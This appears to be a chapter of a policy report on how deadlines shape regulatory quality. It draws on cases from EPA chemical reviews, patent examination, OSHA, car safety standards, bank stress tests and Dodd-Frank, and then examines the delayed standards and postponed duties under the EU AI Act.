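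The agency got that far by narrowing the evaluations. It left out many of the ways people are exposed to these chemicals through air, water and waste, arguing that other environmental laws covered them and citing the deadline among its reasons. The asbestos evaluation covered only chrysotile, the one type that companies still imported, and not the old insulation and tiles already in millions of buildings. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2019 that the EPA could not ignore such "legacy" uses, so the agency put them off to a second part.

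The second part appeared in November 2024. That month, the EPA also completed a supplement on 1,4-dioxane, a solvent and industrial by-product, because the original evaluation had not covered the chemical's contamination of drinking water. The agency had also revised its conclusions on most of the other chemicals, partly because it no longer assumed that workers always wear protective equipment. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had separately criticised how the EPA chose and weighed the studies behind its evaluations.

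The EPA produced ten documents that looked finished within about seven months of the deadline, then spent almost four years on what it had left out. The deadline doesn't explain all of this. The narrow scope and the assumption about protective equipment suited an administration that wanted lighter regulation, the next administration reversed them, and in 2025 the EPA proposed to change the approach again. A longer deadline might not have led to a broader evaluation in 2020, but it would have removed lack of time as a reasonable argument for a narrow one.

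### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent reviews provide a better test of what happens when a reviewer simply has less time, though they have little to do with safety. The US Patent Office sets workload targets that give examiners an average of about 19 hours to read an application, search for earlier inventions and write a decision. The allowance shrinks with each promotion, and the most senior examiners get roughly half as long as the most junior.

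In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed the same examiners through a series of promotions that reduced their time to review each application. With less time, examiners searched less thoroughly, raised fewer objections and granted more patents, and the additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality.

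The problem of hard cases is much smaller here, because applications reach examiners largely without regard to difficulty. Promoted examiners also have more experience, which might itself make them more inclined to grant patents, so Frakes and Wasserman accounted for experience separately. Their study is probably the cleanest evidence that less time by itself weakens scrutiny. It also shows that examiners with less time err toward granting patents, which takes less work than finding and explaining a reason to refuse.

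In a companion study, *Procrastination in the Workplace*, the same researchers found that examiners completed nearly half of their first reports immediately before a deadline. Those hurried reports did less harm than one might expect. Most of the harm was delay, because examiners had to correct their work in later rounds. A patent application usually goes through several exchanges between the examiner and the applicant, so a careless first report needn't lead to a bad patent.

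### From drug reviews to AI tests

When AI models are tested to a fixed date, decisions are likely to bunch just before it. This hardly matters for models that are easy to test, because the testers will have finished. But if a model does something unexpected late in testing, they will need to design a new test and have no time to run it. The last items on the schedule are also likely to suffer, as drug labels apparently did. For an AI model, those may be the conditions of release, such as which safeguards the developer must switch on and who gets access first.

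AI testers have to run more of the tests themselves before their deadline than FDA reviewers do. By the time a company applies to the FDA, it has usually spent five to ten years on human trials, and the agency's reviewers spend the review period checking the results. Government testers who see a model for up to 30 days before release, or outside testers who get it from the developer shortly before launch, have to run much of the experiment in that time. They are closer to the EPA's chemical reviewers, who start with almost no data. Findings about the last two months of a ten-month drug review may therefore understate how much a 30-day window affects an AI test.

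The FDA can also reject an application, or ask for more evidence and set a new deadline when the company replies, so reviewers can meet the deadline without approving a drug they don't understand. Under a voluntary arrangement, testers who run out of time can warn the developer, but the release may go ahead anyway. A drug also stays the same molecule after approval, so doctors' reports accumulate about the same product the FDA reviewed. A developer can give a model new tools or replace it within months, long before anyone could gather the kind of record that Carpenter and Downing used.

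AI testers could adopt the FDA's practice of checking that an application is complete before the ten-month clock starts. The 30 days would then start only when the developer has handed over the final model, working access for the testers and the results of its own tests. Otherwise a developer could use up the 30 days by sending them late.

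## Rules and test methods issued in haste: four case histories

Statistics on rules and drug approvals can suggest that haste does harm, but they rarely show what officials left out or how long the damage lasted. Four well-known cases give more detail: workplace safety and car safety in the United States, bank stress tests in the United States and Europe, and the American financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. These cases are remembered because something went right or wrong, so they can't show how often hurried rules fail, but even one case can prove that an outcome is possible. Where two agencies carried out the same law, or officials tested the same bank twice, comparing the results can rule out some explanations.

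### Workplace safety: thousands of rules in a month

The Occupational Safety and Health Act took effect on April 28, 1971. Congress wanted the new agency, OSHA, to "start life on the run", according to Regulation's *In Search of OSHA* (1977). For two years, the law let officials turn existing federal standards and industry codes into binding rules without the usual proposal, public comment or hearing. The law, as reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, required them to act "as soon as practicable" within that period but let them leave out any standard that would not improve safety.

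Workers in much of the country had little other protection. *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, a 1985 chapter from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cites a 1968 survey in which only 20 states and jurisdictions had occupational health programmes and most states had more game wardens than safety inspectors. Private bodies had written detailed safety codes, but compliance was voluntary.

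OSHA published its first package of standards on May 29, 1971, one month after the law took effect, and employers had to comply from August 27, according to the agency's own history (OSHA 2009). *Liberalism at Work*, a book on the agency's early years, counts more than 4,000 standards for general industry, plus further sets for construction and other sectors. The Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973* notes that OSHA adopted the industry codes word for word and all at once, although it could have phased them in over two years. The two-year deadline therefore didn't force the haste, since officials had 23 months left and could have used some of them to remove rules that did nothing for safety.

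Large companies already knew the codes, but many small ones did not, and they complained to Congress in large numbers. One much-mocked rule required split toilet seats. In 1972, members introduced more than 80 bills to limit OSHA's powers. Congress twice passed an exemption for small employers, but President Nixon vetoed the spending bills that contained it because of their cost.

When Eula Bingham took over OSHA in 1977, she told inspectors to ignore violations unrelated to safety or health, according to the Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981*. The next year, OSHA revoked 928 provisions, about 10% of the words in its standards, according to the department's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*. Deleting these trivial rules had taken seven years. (*Liberalism at Work* gives the number as 982, so one figure probably has two digits transposed.)

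Resources' *Workplace Hazards* called the industry codes OSHA's biggest embarrassment but not its most serious shortcoming. The chemical limits in the same package have probably mattered more. By 1968, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, had recommended limits for nearly 400 substances in workplace air. Its members approved the limits by vote and offered them as guides. The Labor Department made them binding on federal contractors in 1969, and OSHA extended them to industry generally in 1971. Because OSHA used the shortcut, the guides became national law without anyone having to show that each limit was low enough.

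Congress had expected OSHA to keep improving the limits, but 95% of the agency's limits had not changed since 1971, according to a trade-press article, ISHN's *OSHA* (2015). OSHA acknowledges in *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) that the limits were largely based on the immediate effects of exposure and did not account for later research on illness from years of exposure at lower levels. Howard and Smith (2021) write in *Occupational Safety and Health Law* that most of OSHA's standards of every kind still date from the start-up period and are widely viewed as obsolete.

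### Why OSHA couldn't update its own limits

By 1988, OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances under the normal procedure. At that pace it would have needed decades to review the chemicals already in use, so it tried to update its exposure limits in one rulemaking. The final rule of January 1989 lowered the limits for 212 substances, set new ones for 164 and left 52 unchanged. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

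Industry groups thought the rule was poorly supported, and unions thought many of the limits were too weak. They challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428. In its opinion (Justia, *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*), the court accepted that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule. But for each limit, OSHA had to show that workers faced a significant risk at the existing level, that the new limit would reduce it as far as feasible, and that each affected industry could comply and afford to.

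OSHA had mostly summarised a few studies of each substance and then announced a limit. Where the limit was far below the level at which the studies had found harm, the agency said it had applied a safety factor but didn't explain how it had chosen the factor. Its economic analysis was also too broad. To judge whether dry cleaners could afford a limit on the solvent perchloroethylene, OSHA compared their costs with the profits of all "personal services", a category that includes barbers and funeral homes. It did no such analysis for companies that degrease metal parts, the other main users of the solvent.

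Lack of time also made some limits too lenient. OSHA's figures implied that its new limit for vinyl bromide, which causes cancer, would still lead to 40 extra deaths per 1,000 exposed workers. Its only stated reason for not setting a lower limit was that such a large rulemaking left no time for detailed analysis. No statute set a deadline for the 1989 rule. OSHA created the time pressure itself by taking on 428 substances at once and initially allowing 47 days for comment.

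After the ruling, OSHA returned to the earlier limits (*Air Contaminants*, 1993). It had adopted the 1971 limits without having to meet the standard of proof that the court applied to their replacements, and its power to do so had expired in 1973. This made the early limits very hard to change, and it is probably the clearest example of lock-in in the history of American safety rules. OSHA tried again in 1995, starting with 60 substances. It cut the list to 20 and then to seven, studied those for several years, and issued no rule.

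It is hard to say how much harm the frozen limits have done. The estimate of 683 deaths a year came from the analysis that the court found inadequate. OSHA later found that exposure to some of the seven substances had fallen considerably since 1989 and that some companies had voluntarily reduced it to safe levels. Even an outdated limit may have protected workers in states that had none before 1971. The narrower case against Congress is that it made the limits easy for OSHA to adopt but difficult to revise, and set a deadline only for adopting them.

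### Car safety: twenty standards and one bad dummy

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law on September 9, 1966. It gave the government until January 31, 1967, less than five months, to issue the first national safety standards for cars. Congress told officials to base them on existing standards and to issue new or revised ones a year later.

The regulators had a good deal of existing work to draw on. The General Services Administration, which buys cars for the federal government, already had safety requirements for them, and the Society of Automotive Engineers published recommended designs and tests. The new safety agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed 23 standards in December 1966 and issued 20 of them on the due date. These covered seat belts, brakes, windscreens and steering columns that collapse in a crash, among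 other things. Most took effect at the start of 1968.

Ralph Nader, whose book on unsafe cars had helped get the law passed, complained that the agency had given in to manufacturers and weakened the standards. Some of the standards still worked. NHTSA later estimated that collapsible steering columns reduced a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash by about 12%. Manufacturers had begun fitting them before the standard took effect, so not all of the benefit came from the deadline. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefits of the standards by driving less carefully, though most later research found that any such effect was smaller than he claimed.

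Like OSHA, NHTSA borrowed its first standards, but it issued 20 rather than thousands, took public comments on them, and held some proposals back. The deadline seems to have done little harm because officials were mostly choosing among features that engineers already knew how to build and test.

NHTSA ran into trouble when it moved beyond existing designs. In the early 1970s, it required all cars built after August 15, 1975, to protect people in the front seats without any action on their part, which in practice meant airbags or automatic belts. A manufacturer would crash a car carrying instrumented dummies into a barrier, and the forces on each dummy's head, chest and legs had to stay below set limits. The agency used a dummy specification that the Society of Automotive Engineers had published in 1968.

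Chrysler and other manufacturers sued. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld most of the agency's actions, including its power to require technology that companies had not yet perfected. But the 1966 law required standards to be "objective", and the judges took this to mean that a test must give the same result when repeated under identical conditions. The dummy specification was too loose for that. It did not define, for example, how easily the neck should bend or how the chest should respond to a blow. Two dummies could both meet the specification and give different readings in the same crash, so a car might pass with one and fail with the other.

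The court sent the rule back and postponed the requirement until a reasonable time after the agency had issued a proper test specification. Companies would therefore not have to comply before they could find out whether their cars passed. In 1973 the agency adopted a much more precisely specified dummy, developed by General Motors.

Manufacturers didn't have to start phasing in automatic protection until their 1987 models. That delay came mostly from successive administrations rewriting, postponing and cancelling the rule, not from the dummy. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983. Still, the agency had lost the 1975 date partly because of a flaw in the dummy that it could fix within a year, and it might have kept that date if it had finished the dummy first.

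The better dummy still represented only an average-sized man. NHTSA required airbags to protect such a dummy without a seat belt, which took a powerful bag, and in the 1990s some of these bags killed children and small adults who were sitting too close. The agency attributed about 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags in low-speed crashes, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before 1998, although airbags saved many thousands of other people. A 2000 rule added tests with dummies of small women and children. The 1972 case had made the test repeatable, but the manufacturers hadn't challenged whether the dummy resembled everyone at risk, so the judges had no reason to consider it.

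### Bank stress tests: fast in America, fast in Europe

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital (money from its owners that can absorb losses). On February 10, 2009, the US Treasury announced that regulators would test the country's largest banks together. They aimed to finish by the end of April. No law set that date, but investors were watching closely and a long delay would have alarmed them.

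Nobody had run a common public test on all of these banks before, although regulators had examined them for years and the banks had their own models of losses. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts worked on the 19 largest groups, which held about two-thirds of US banking assets. The banks estimated their own losses under two scenarios. Officials then compared the figures across banks and with their own estimates, and adjusted those that looked too optimistic.

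The results came out on May 7. In the harsher scenario, the 19 groups would lose about $600 billion over two years, and ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. The Federal Reserve published each bank's estimated losses by type of loan. Banks had until November to raise the money, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not get from investors. Nine of the ten raised enough privately, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, took more public money.

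Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, later called the test one of the turning points of the crisis because it gave investors credible information about losses. The test was not the only cause of the recovery, since share prices had begun to rise in March and the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on an enormous scale. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, but learned from the test how large the shortfalls were.

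The test was also not especially accurate or free from pressure. Its harsher scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, but the actual figure was 9.3%. The Wall Street Journal reported that banks had argued down some early estimates of their capital shortfalls, in Citigroup's case from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion. Regulators said they had corrected errors and counted capital the banks had already arranged to raise. Still, the test found large shortfalls and came with the means to fill them.

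The European Union tried something similar in 2010, when investors were worried about Greece and the banks that had lent to European governments. No results for individual banks were published after the first EU-wide test in 2009. In June 2010, EU leaders agreed to publish each bank's results from the new test in the second half of July. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors coordinated the work, but national supervisors tested the banks in their own countries.

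The committee published the results for 91 banks on July 23. Only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. At the end of November, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue by the EU, the International Monetary Fund and others, largely because of its banks. In December the government took control of Allied Irish.

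Both tests were quick, so speed can't explain their different outcomes. The recession in the European scenario wasn't obviously milder either. It assumed growth over two years about three percentage points below the official forecast, almost the same as the gap between the two American scenarios. But the European test was more lenient about which losses counted. It applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading, although OECD economists found that banks held the great majority of their government bonds outside their trading accounts. It also let banks count some weaker forms of capital towards the pass mark, whereas the American test set an additional minimum for ordinary shareholders' money.

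European supervisors also had less reason to find a large capital shortfall. If an American bank failed the test, the Treasury could cover the shortfall. A European bank that couldn't find investors would have to turn to its own government, and Ireland's was already in financial trouble. Reporting a shortfall that nobody could cover might have started the panic that the test was supposed to prevent.

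For comparison, Ireland's central bank soon retested four domestic banks under the terms of the country's rescue, with an outside firm, BlackRock, estimating their loan losses. After about four months of work, the central bank found that the four needed €24 billion, including €13.3 billion for Allied Irish and €5.2 billion for Bank of Ireland.

| | United States, 2009 | European Union, 2010 | Ireland, 2011 |
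|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 4 |
| Capital shortfall found | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €24 billion |
| Who estimated loan losses | Banks, checked by federal officials | Banks and national supervisors | An outside firm, reviewed by the central bank |
| Detail published | Losses for each bank by type of loan | Total losses for each bank, and most banks' holdings of government bonds | Losses for each bank by type of loan |
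| Money to fill the gap | Promised by the US Treasury | Left to each government | €35 billion set aside in the rescue |

Ireland's economic outlook had worsened since July 2010, and the new test required more capital, so the difference in results can't be put down to methods alone. But this was another fast test of the same banks, and it found a large capital shortfall where the earlier one had found none. Independent estimates, fuller disclosure and money to back the result were all introduced at once, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. The European test did publish most banks' holdings of government debt, which was very useful because analysts could apply harsher losses to those figures and work out for themselves which banks would have failed.

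The Federal Reserve has repeated its test regularly since 2011 with new scenarios, so the choices officials made in ten weeks did not become permanent. But repetition alone didn't make the European tests reliable. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the EU's next test, in July 2011, and needed a rescue that October.

### Dodd-Frank: late rules, thin analysis and unusable records

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010. It required more than 400 rules within a year, according to Wu. The law firm Davis Polk, which tracked the rules, counted about 400, of which only about 280 had fixed deadlines, some of them after the first year.

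The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had one of the hardest jobs. It regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. The CFTC had long overseen derivatives traded on exchanges, but a law passed in 2000 had left most private contracts, called swaps, outside its reach. It now had about 360 days to write most of the rules for the swaps market, with a staff of about 700.

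By Davis Polk's count, agencies missed about three in five of the deadlines that had passed by July 2013. As of May 2023, they had written only 224 of the rules, some of them not final, according to House committee figures that Wu cites. Some CFTC commissioners complained in 2010 that they had to move too quickly, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee said getting the rules right was more important than speed. Their complaint was reasonable, but a one-year deadline can't explain why an agency still hadn't finished its rules after twelve years.

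In 2011, the CFTC's inspector general published two critical reports on how the agency's staff had weighed costs and benefits in the first batch of proposals. The law required the agency to consider costs and benefits before issuing a rule, but not to quantify them. The inspector general found that lawyers had dominated the work and economists had played a lesser part. Staff had treated the analysis largely as a legal formality, reusing standard wording instead of examining what was specific to each rule. After the first report, the CFTC gave its economists a larger role in the final rules.

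This looks like the damage that the theory of deadlines predicts, since the documents contained the required section but little reasoning. However, the deadlines may not have been the main cause, because the CFTC had long treated the requirement as undemanding and might have written thin analyses without any time pressure.

Three of the Dodd-Frank rules that courts struck down are often used as evidence of haste, but none is a very good example.

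In July 2011, an appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that let large shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. The judges sharply criticised the agency's economic analysis. But the Dodd-Frank Act had allowed the rule without requiring it or setting a deadline, and the SEC had first proposed it a year before the law passed.

A second rule capped how large a bet any trader could hold in commodities such as oil. The CFTC had to set some of the caps within 180 days but took about 15 months. A judge struck the rule down in September 2012 because the agency had assumed the law required caps whether or not they were necessary, when the law's wording was ambiguous. The CFTC didn't adopt a replacement until October 2020.

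The third case is an SEC rule that required oil and mining companies to disclose what they paid to governments. The SEC issued it in August 2012, 16 months late, and a judge struck it down in 2013, mainly because the agency had misread the law as requiring it to publish every company's report. Congress cancelled the second version in 2017, and the SEC adopted a third version in December 2020.

In both cases that had deadlines, the agency missed its deadline and lost mainly on how it had read the statute. A few more months of economic analysis would not have saved either rule. The long delays before the replacement rules show how long a legal mistake can set back a rule, whether or not haste caused it.

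The strongest evidence that haste did damage comes from a less famous rule on reporting swaps. Before 2008, regulators couldn't see who owed what to whom in this market, and Dodd-Frank required traders to report their contracts to central databases. The CFTC adopted its main reporting rules in December 2011, about five months after the deadline, and companies began reporting a year later. But the agency hadn't specified the format in enough detail, so companies and databases recorded the same kind of trade in different ways, and officials had trouble combining the records.

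In March 2013, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said that the agency's staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data. The Whale was a JPMorgan trader whose enormous bets on swaps had lost the bank more than $6 billion the previous year. The CFTC was collecting the required reports but couldn't use them for one of their most obvious purposes. The agency adopted a standard format in 2020, and companies had to follow it from December 2022, ten years after they had started reporting.

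The SEC, which was responsible for a smaller part of the same market, including swaps on the debt of a single company, took much longer. Companies did not have to report those contracts until November 2021, almost nine years after the CFTC's reporting began. Until then, regulators relied largely on records that the industry kept voluntarily. The delay allowed the SEC to learn from the mistakes of the CFTC, whose early start had given officials years of poor data. The SEC also temporarily let companies report in the CFTC's format, so they didn't have to build a separate system. Neither agency tried requiring a few standard fields by the original date and adding the rest once officials had tested whether they could use them.

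## The European Union's AI Act: late standards, late guidance and postponed duties

The CFTC made traders report their swaps before it had settled the format, and the European Union nearly did something similar with its AI Act. Companies selling "high-risk" AI systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, and legislators assumed that technical standards and official guidance would exist by then to explain how. Most of these documents were not ready. An amendment postponing the duties by 16 months took effect six days before the deadline.

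### A chain of dates

The August 2026 date applied to systems that make or support decisions about people, for instance in hiring, education, credit or policing. Makers of AI safety components for products the EU already regulates, such as toys and medical devices, had until August 2027.

The Act states only general requirements, so its timetable depended on harmonised standards to supply the detail. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared. They were due in April 2025, about 16 months before companies had to comply. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, then missed a new one in August that the Commission had set in June when it updated its request, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026. The August date was unrealistic, since the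 two organisations had said months earlier that the work would run into 2026, according to Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.

| What was due | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | One in legal effect from October 2026, the rest still in draft that month |
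| Guidance on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft published 19 May 2026 |
| Duties for systems used in hiring, credit, policing and similar areas | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

CEN and CENELEC faced no real penalty for being late, so their dates were only targets. The Act set a date for the Commission's guidance, but missing it had no automatic consequences. Only companies faced a hard deadline, backed by fines, and they could not issue the missing standards and guidance themselves.

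### Why the standards were late

Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, writes in his newsletter that the delay arose partly because the standards organisations had few resources and a tight timetable for a large set of complex documents. He also says that their joint committee, JTC 21, was one of the largest and most diverse in memory and had to reach consensus, and that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established practice. A presentation in the files of the Council of the EU adds that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards.

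The lack of established practice is probably the hardest problem to fix, because adding drafters or meetings helps only a little. A standards committee usually writes down what competent companies already do, but there is no agreed way, for example, to measure bias in a system that screens job applicants or to decide how much bias is too much.

The order in which the drafts advanced mostly fits this explanation. The first standard to come out covers quality management, which is how a company organises its procedures, responsibilities and records. Industry has used quality management standards for decades. The drafters agreed unanimously on its text on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps produce for the committee. At that point, the documents on bias and datasets had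 not reached the "working draft" stage, and the committee had only recently approved new scopes for the ones on human oversight, accuracy and robustness. All of them had been due in August. The standard on risk management doesn't fit the explanation, because it is also late even though companies have plenty of experience with risk management.

The committee couldn't adopt an existing text even for quality management. An international standard for managing AI had been available since 2023, but the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had judged that standard unsuitable because its purpose and concept of risk differed from the Act's. OSHA, by contrast, copied industry codes in 1971.

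In February 2025, before the drafts were due, about a dozen Commission officials also reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together. The officials' checklist called for tests that others could reproduce, a quality that an American court had found missing from NHTSA's crash dummy. The Commission in effect accepted a delay to avoid poor standards. Without the review, the committee might have delivered such standards sooner, and companies would then have built their systems around them.

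Legislators caused part of the delay. The drafters started from a request written before the law was final, and the version that matched the final law arrived two months before the second deadline. Such delays are common in Europe. Smith mentions a cement standard whose revision has taken more than a decade, and cybersecurity standards for radio equipment that came so late that nearly all manufacturers planned to pay for outside assessments. Legislators had little reason to expect that the first AI standards of their kind would take only two years.

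### Shortcuts, and the objections to them

Normally, a working group agrees on a draft and sends it out for a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and anyone interested can comment. The group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the result.

In autumn 2025, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC cut this procedure short. They first stopped the committee from taking on new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they asked small drafting groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see the results only for information and final comments. The boards also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote on any standard that did well in the enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's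 *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The leaders of several standards projects asked the boards to restore the usual process. They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The committee's chair then drew up a plan that took the objections into account. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, says the fast-tracked drafts dealt mainly with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Consensus was proving especially difficult on these subjects, so the shortcut removed some discussion where it was most useful.

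A small group can write a more coherent text than a large committee, and outsiders could still comment during the enquiry. But a comment does much less good if nobody acts on it until the next version. By then companies will have built their procedures around the version in force and have reasons to resist changes. CEN-CENELEC promised that work on the next version would begin immediately after publication, but gave no date for finishing it. In the earlier worked example, a weak early rule did better than a stronger late one only if the upgrade came within a few years, and this committee has taken more than three years over its first versions.

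Smaller groups also make it more important to know who the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public couldn't see the experts' affiliations. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey is only partly reassuring, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but urged the Commission to push for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

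The shortcuts could not have produced the standards in time for the original date, because the duties were to apply in August 2026 and the shortcuts' target was the last quarter of that year. Progress since then has been slow. The quality management standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, exactly a year after its drafters had agreed on the text. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the standards still in draft in July, including those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, datasets, bias and cybersecurity.

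If those drafts take as long as the first one, any text the drafters agree on after early December 2026 will take effect after the postponed duties begin. To give companies even six months with a finished standard, the drafters would have needed to agree on it by June 2026. Later standards could move faster if the committee skips the formal vote, or more slowly if members of the working group oppose them, as nobody did with the first.

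### Late guidance and a new date

The Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also late, although it did not depend on a standards committee. Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that officials said they needed more time to work through months of feedback. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft published in May 2026 isn't strictly binding but will influence how regulators classify systems. Negotiators had agreed to postpone the duties before the draft appeared. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft gave companies the new dates more than two months before those dates became law.

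The Commission had proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. Under its proposal, the duties for systems used in hiring, credit and similar areas would start six months after it confirmed that standards or other aids to compliance were available, and the duties for safety components would start 12 months after. If the confirmation never came, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The final law dropped the link to the standards and made those two dates fixed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for this change, while SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the link.

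The link would have guaranteed preparation time if the standards arrived early enough. But it would also have given companies on the drafting committee a reason to go slowly, because each month of delay would have postponed their own duties, up to the final date. With fixed dates, a late standard makes compliance harder for those companies, so they have a reason to finish if they believe the date will hold.

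The effects of the postponement may last longer than 16 months. According to the law firm Cooley, a company that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling that type without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Moving the date therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption. The exemption may matter little for products that developers update constantly, but it gives makers of slower-changing products a reason to avoid significant design changes.

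The amendment left other parts of the timetable in place. The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as did most of the duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment. The ban could take effect this quickly partly because it addressed a specific harm and did not have to wait for a new standard, although companies still have to judge which safeguards are adequate.

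### The case for stopping the clock, and against it

Companies had been asking for a delay well before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had also urged one. Several governments had their own reason to want more time, because they had not yet appointed the authorities that were supposed to enforce the Act.

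The companies' best argument was that it was unfair for the authorities to expect them to be on time when the authorities were late with their own work. Chamber of Progress, an American technology group, said companies should get the "breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves. The American court in the crash dummy case reasoned in much the same way when it postponed NHTSA's requirement. But NHTSA's rule made the faulty test compulsory, whereas the AI Act lets a company show in other ways that it meets the requirements. Using those other ways is harder and more expensive, especially for small companies, but not impossible.

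Civil society groups disputed the need for a delay. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, listed the delay among several objections to the amendment. People whose job or loan applications go through these systems will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Some members of the European Parliament also asked how much large technology companies had influenced the proposal, which followed months of pressure from the US government to loosen European rules.

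The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of fixing the Act's practical problems but opposed parts of the proposal, such as ending the registration of systems that companies had classed as not high-risk. Opponents of the proposal did not prevent the postponement, but they did win some changes to its other provisions. The final law kept the registration in a simpler form and restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to correct bias.

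Neither side had much analysis to work with. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical, and held only brief consultations. It estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year, but Niestadt's briefing mentions no estimate of what people affected by the systems would lose. The approaching August deadline may have contributed to the lack of analysis, since the EU had about eight months to pass the amendment before it became useless. If so, the deadline lowered the quality of the decision to move it. Given its stated reason, though, the Commission might have skipped the assessment even with more time.

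In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main problem is its design rather than its dates. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education, so a standard that suits one field may mean almost nothing in another. Some products also need approval under several laws at once, and few organisations are qualified to assess them. She points out that a company that couldn't comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still be waiting for one when the new date comes.

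The slow progress of the drafts supports that last point. She is also probably right that no amount of time will produce a single useful measure of accuracy for both a medical scanner and an exam-marking system. But timing mattered for the quality management standard. It was in print by the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), but following it brought no presumption of compliance until October. Because the duties were delayed until December 2027, companies will have more than a year to use a finished standard with legal effect before that part of the Act applies.

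### A code that came ten weeks late

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The EU relied on a voluntary code of practice to explain how to meet these duties, rather than waiting for standards. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If the code wasn't ready by 2 August, or was inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself.

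Independent experts chosen by the Commission started drafting the code in autumn 2024, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They produced drafts in November, December and March and published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Companies still had time to adjust, because the duties took effect 23 days later and the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaching them until a year after that.

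Several likely reasons explain why the code was so much quicker than the standards. Its drafters had to listen to the participants but didn't need their agreement. They were writing for a small number of large developers instead of every company that sells a hiring tool. The threat of common rules may also have helped, because developers who disliked a draft had to consider that the Commission might write something worse. That threat was a little like a hammer provision, though the Commission was free not to carry it out.

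The code was also easier to write than the standards. Developers who follow it must assess serious risks, set limits and document what they do, but they choose most of the tests themselves. The drafters could finish on time partly because they didn't have to solve the measurement problems that have delayed the standards. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it doesn't bring a presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

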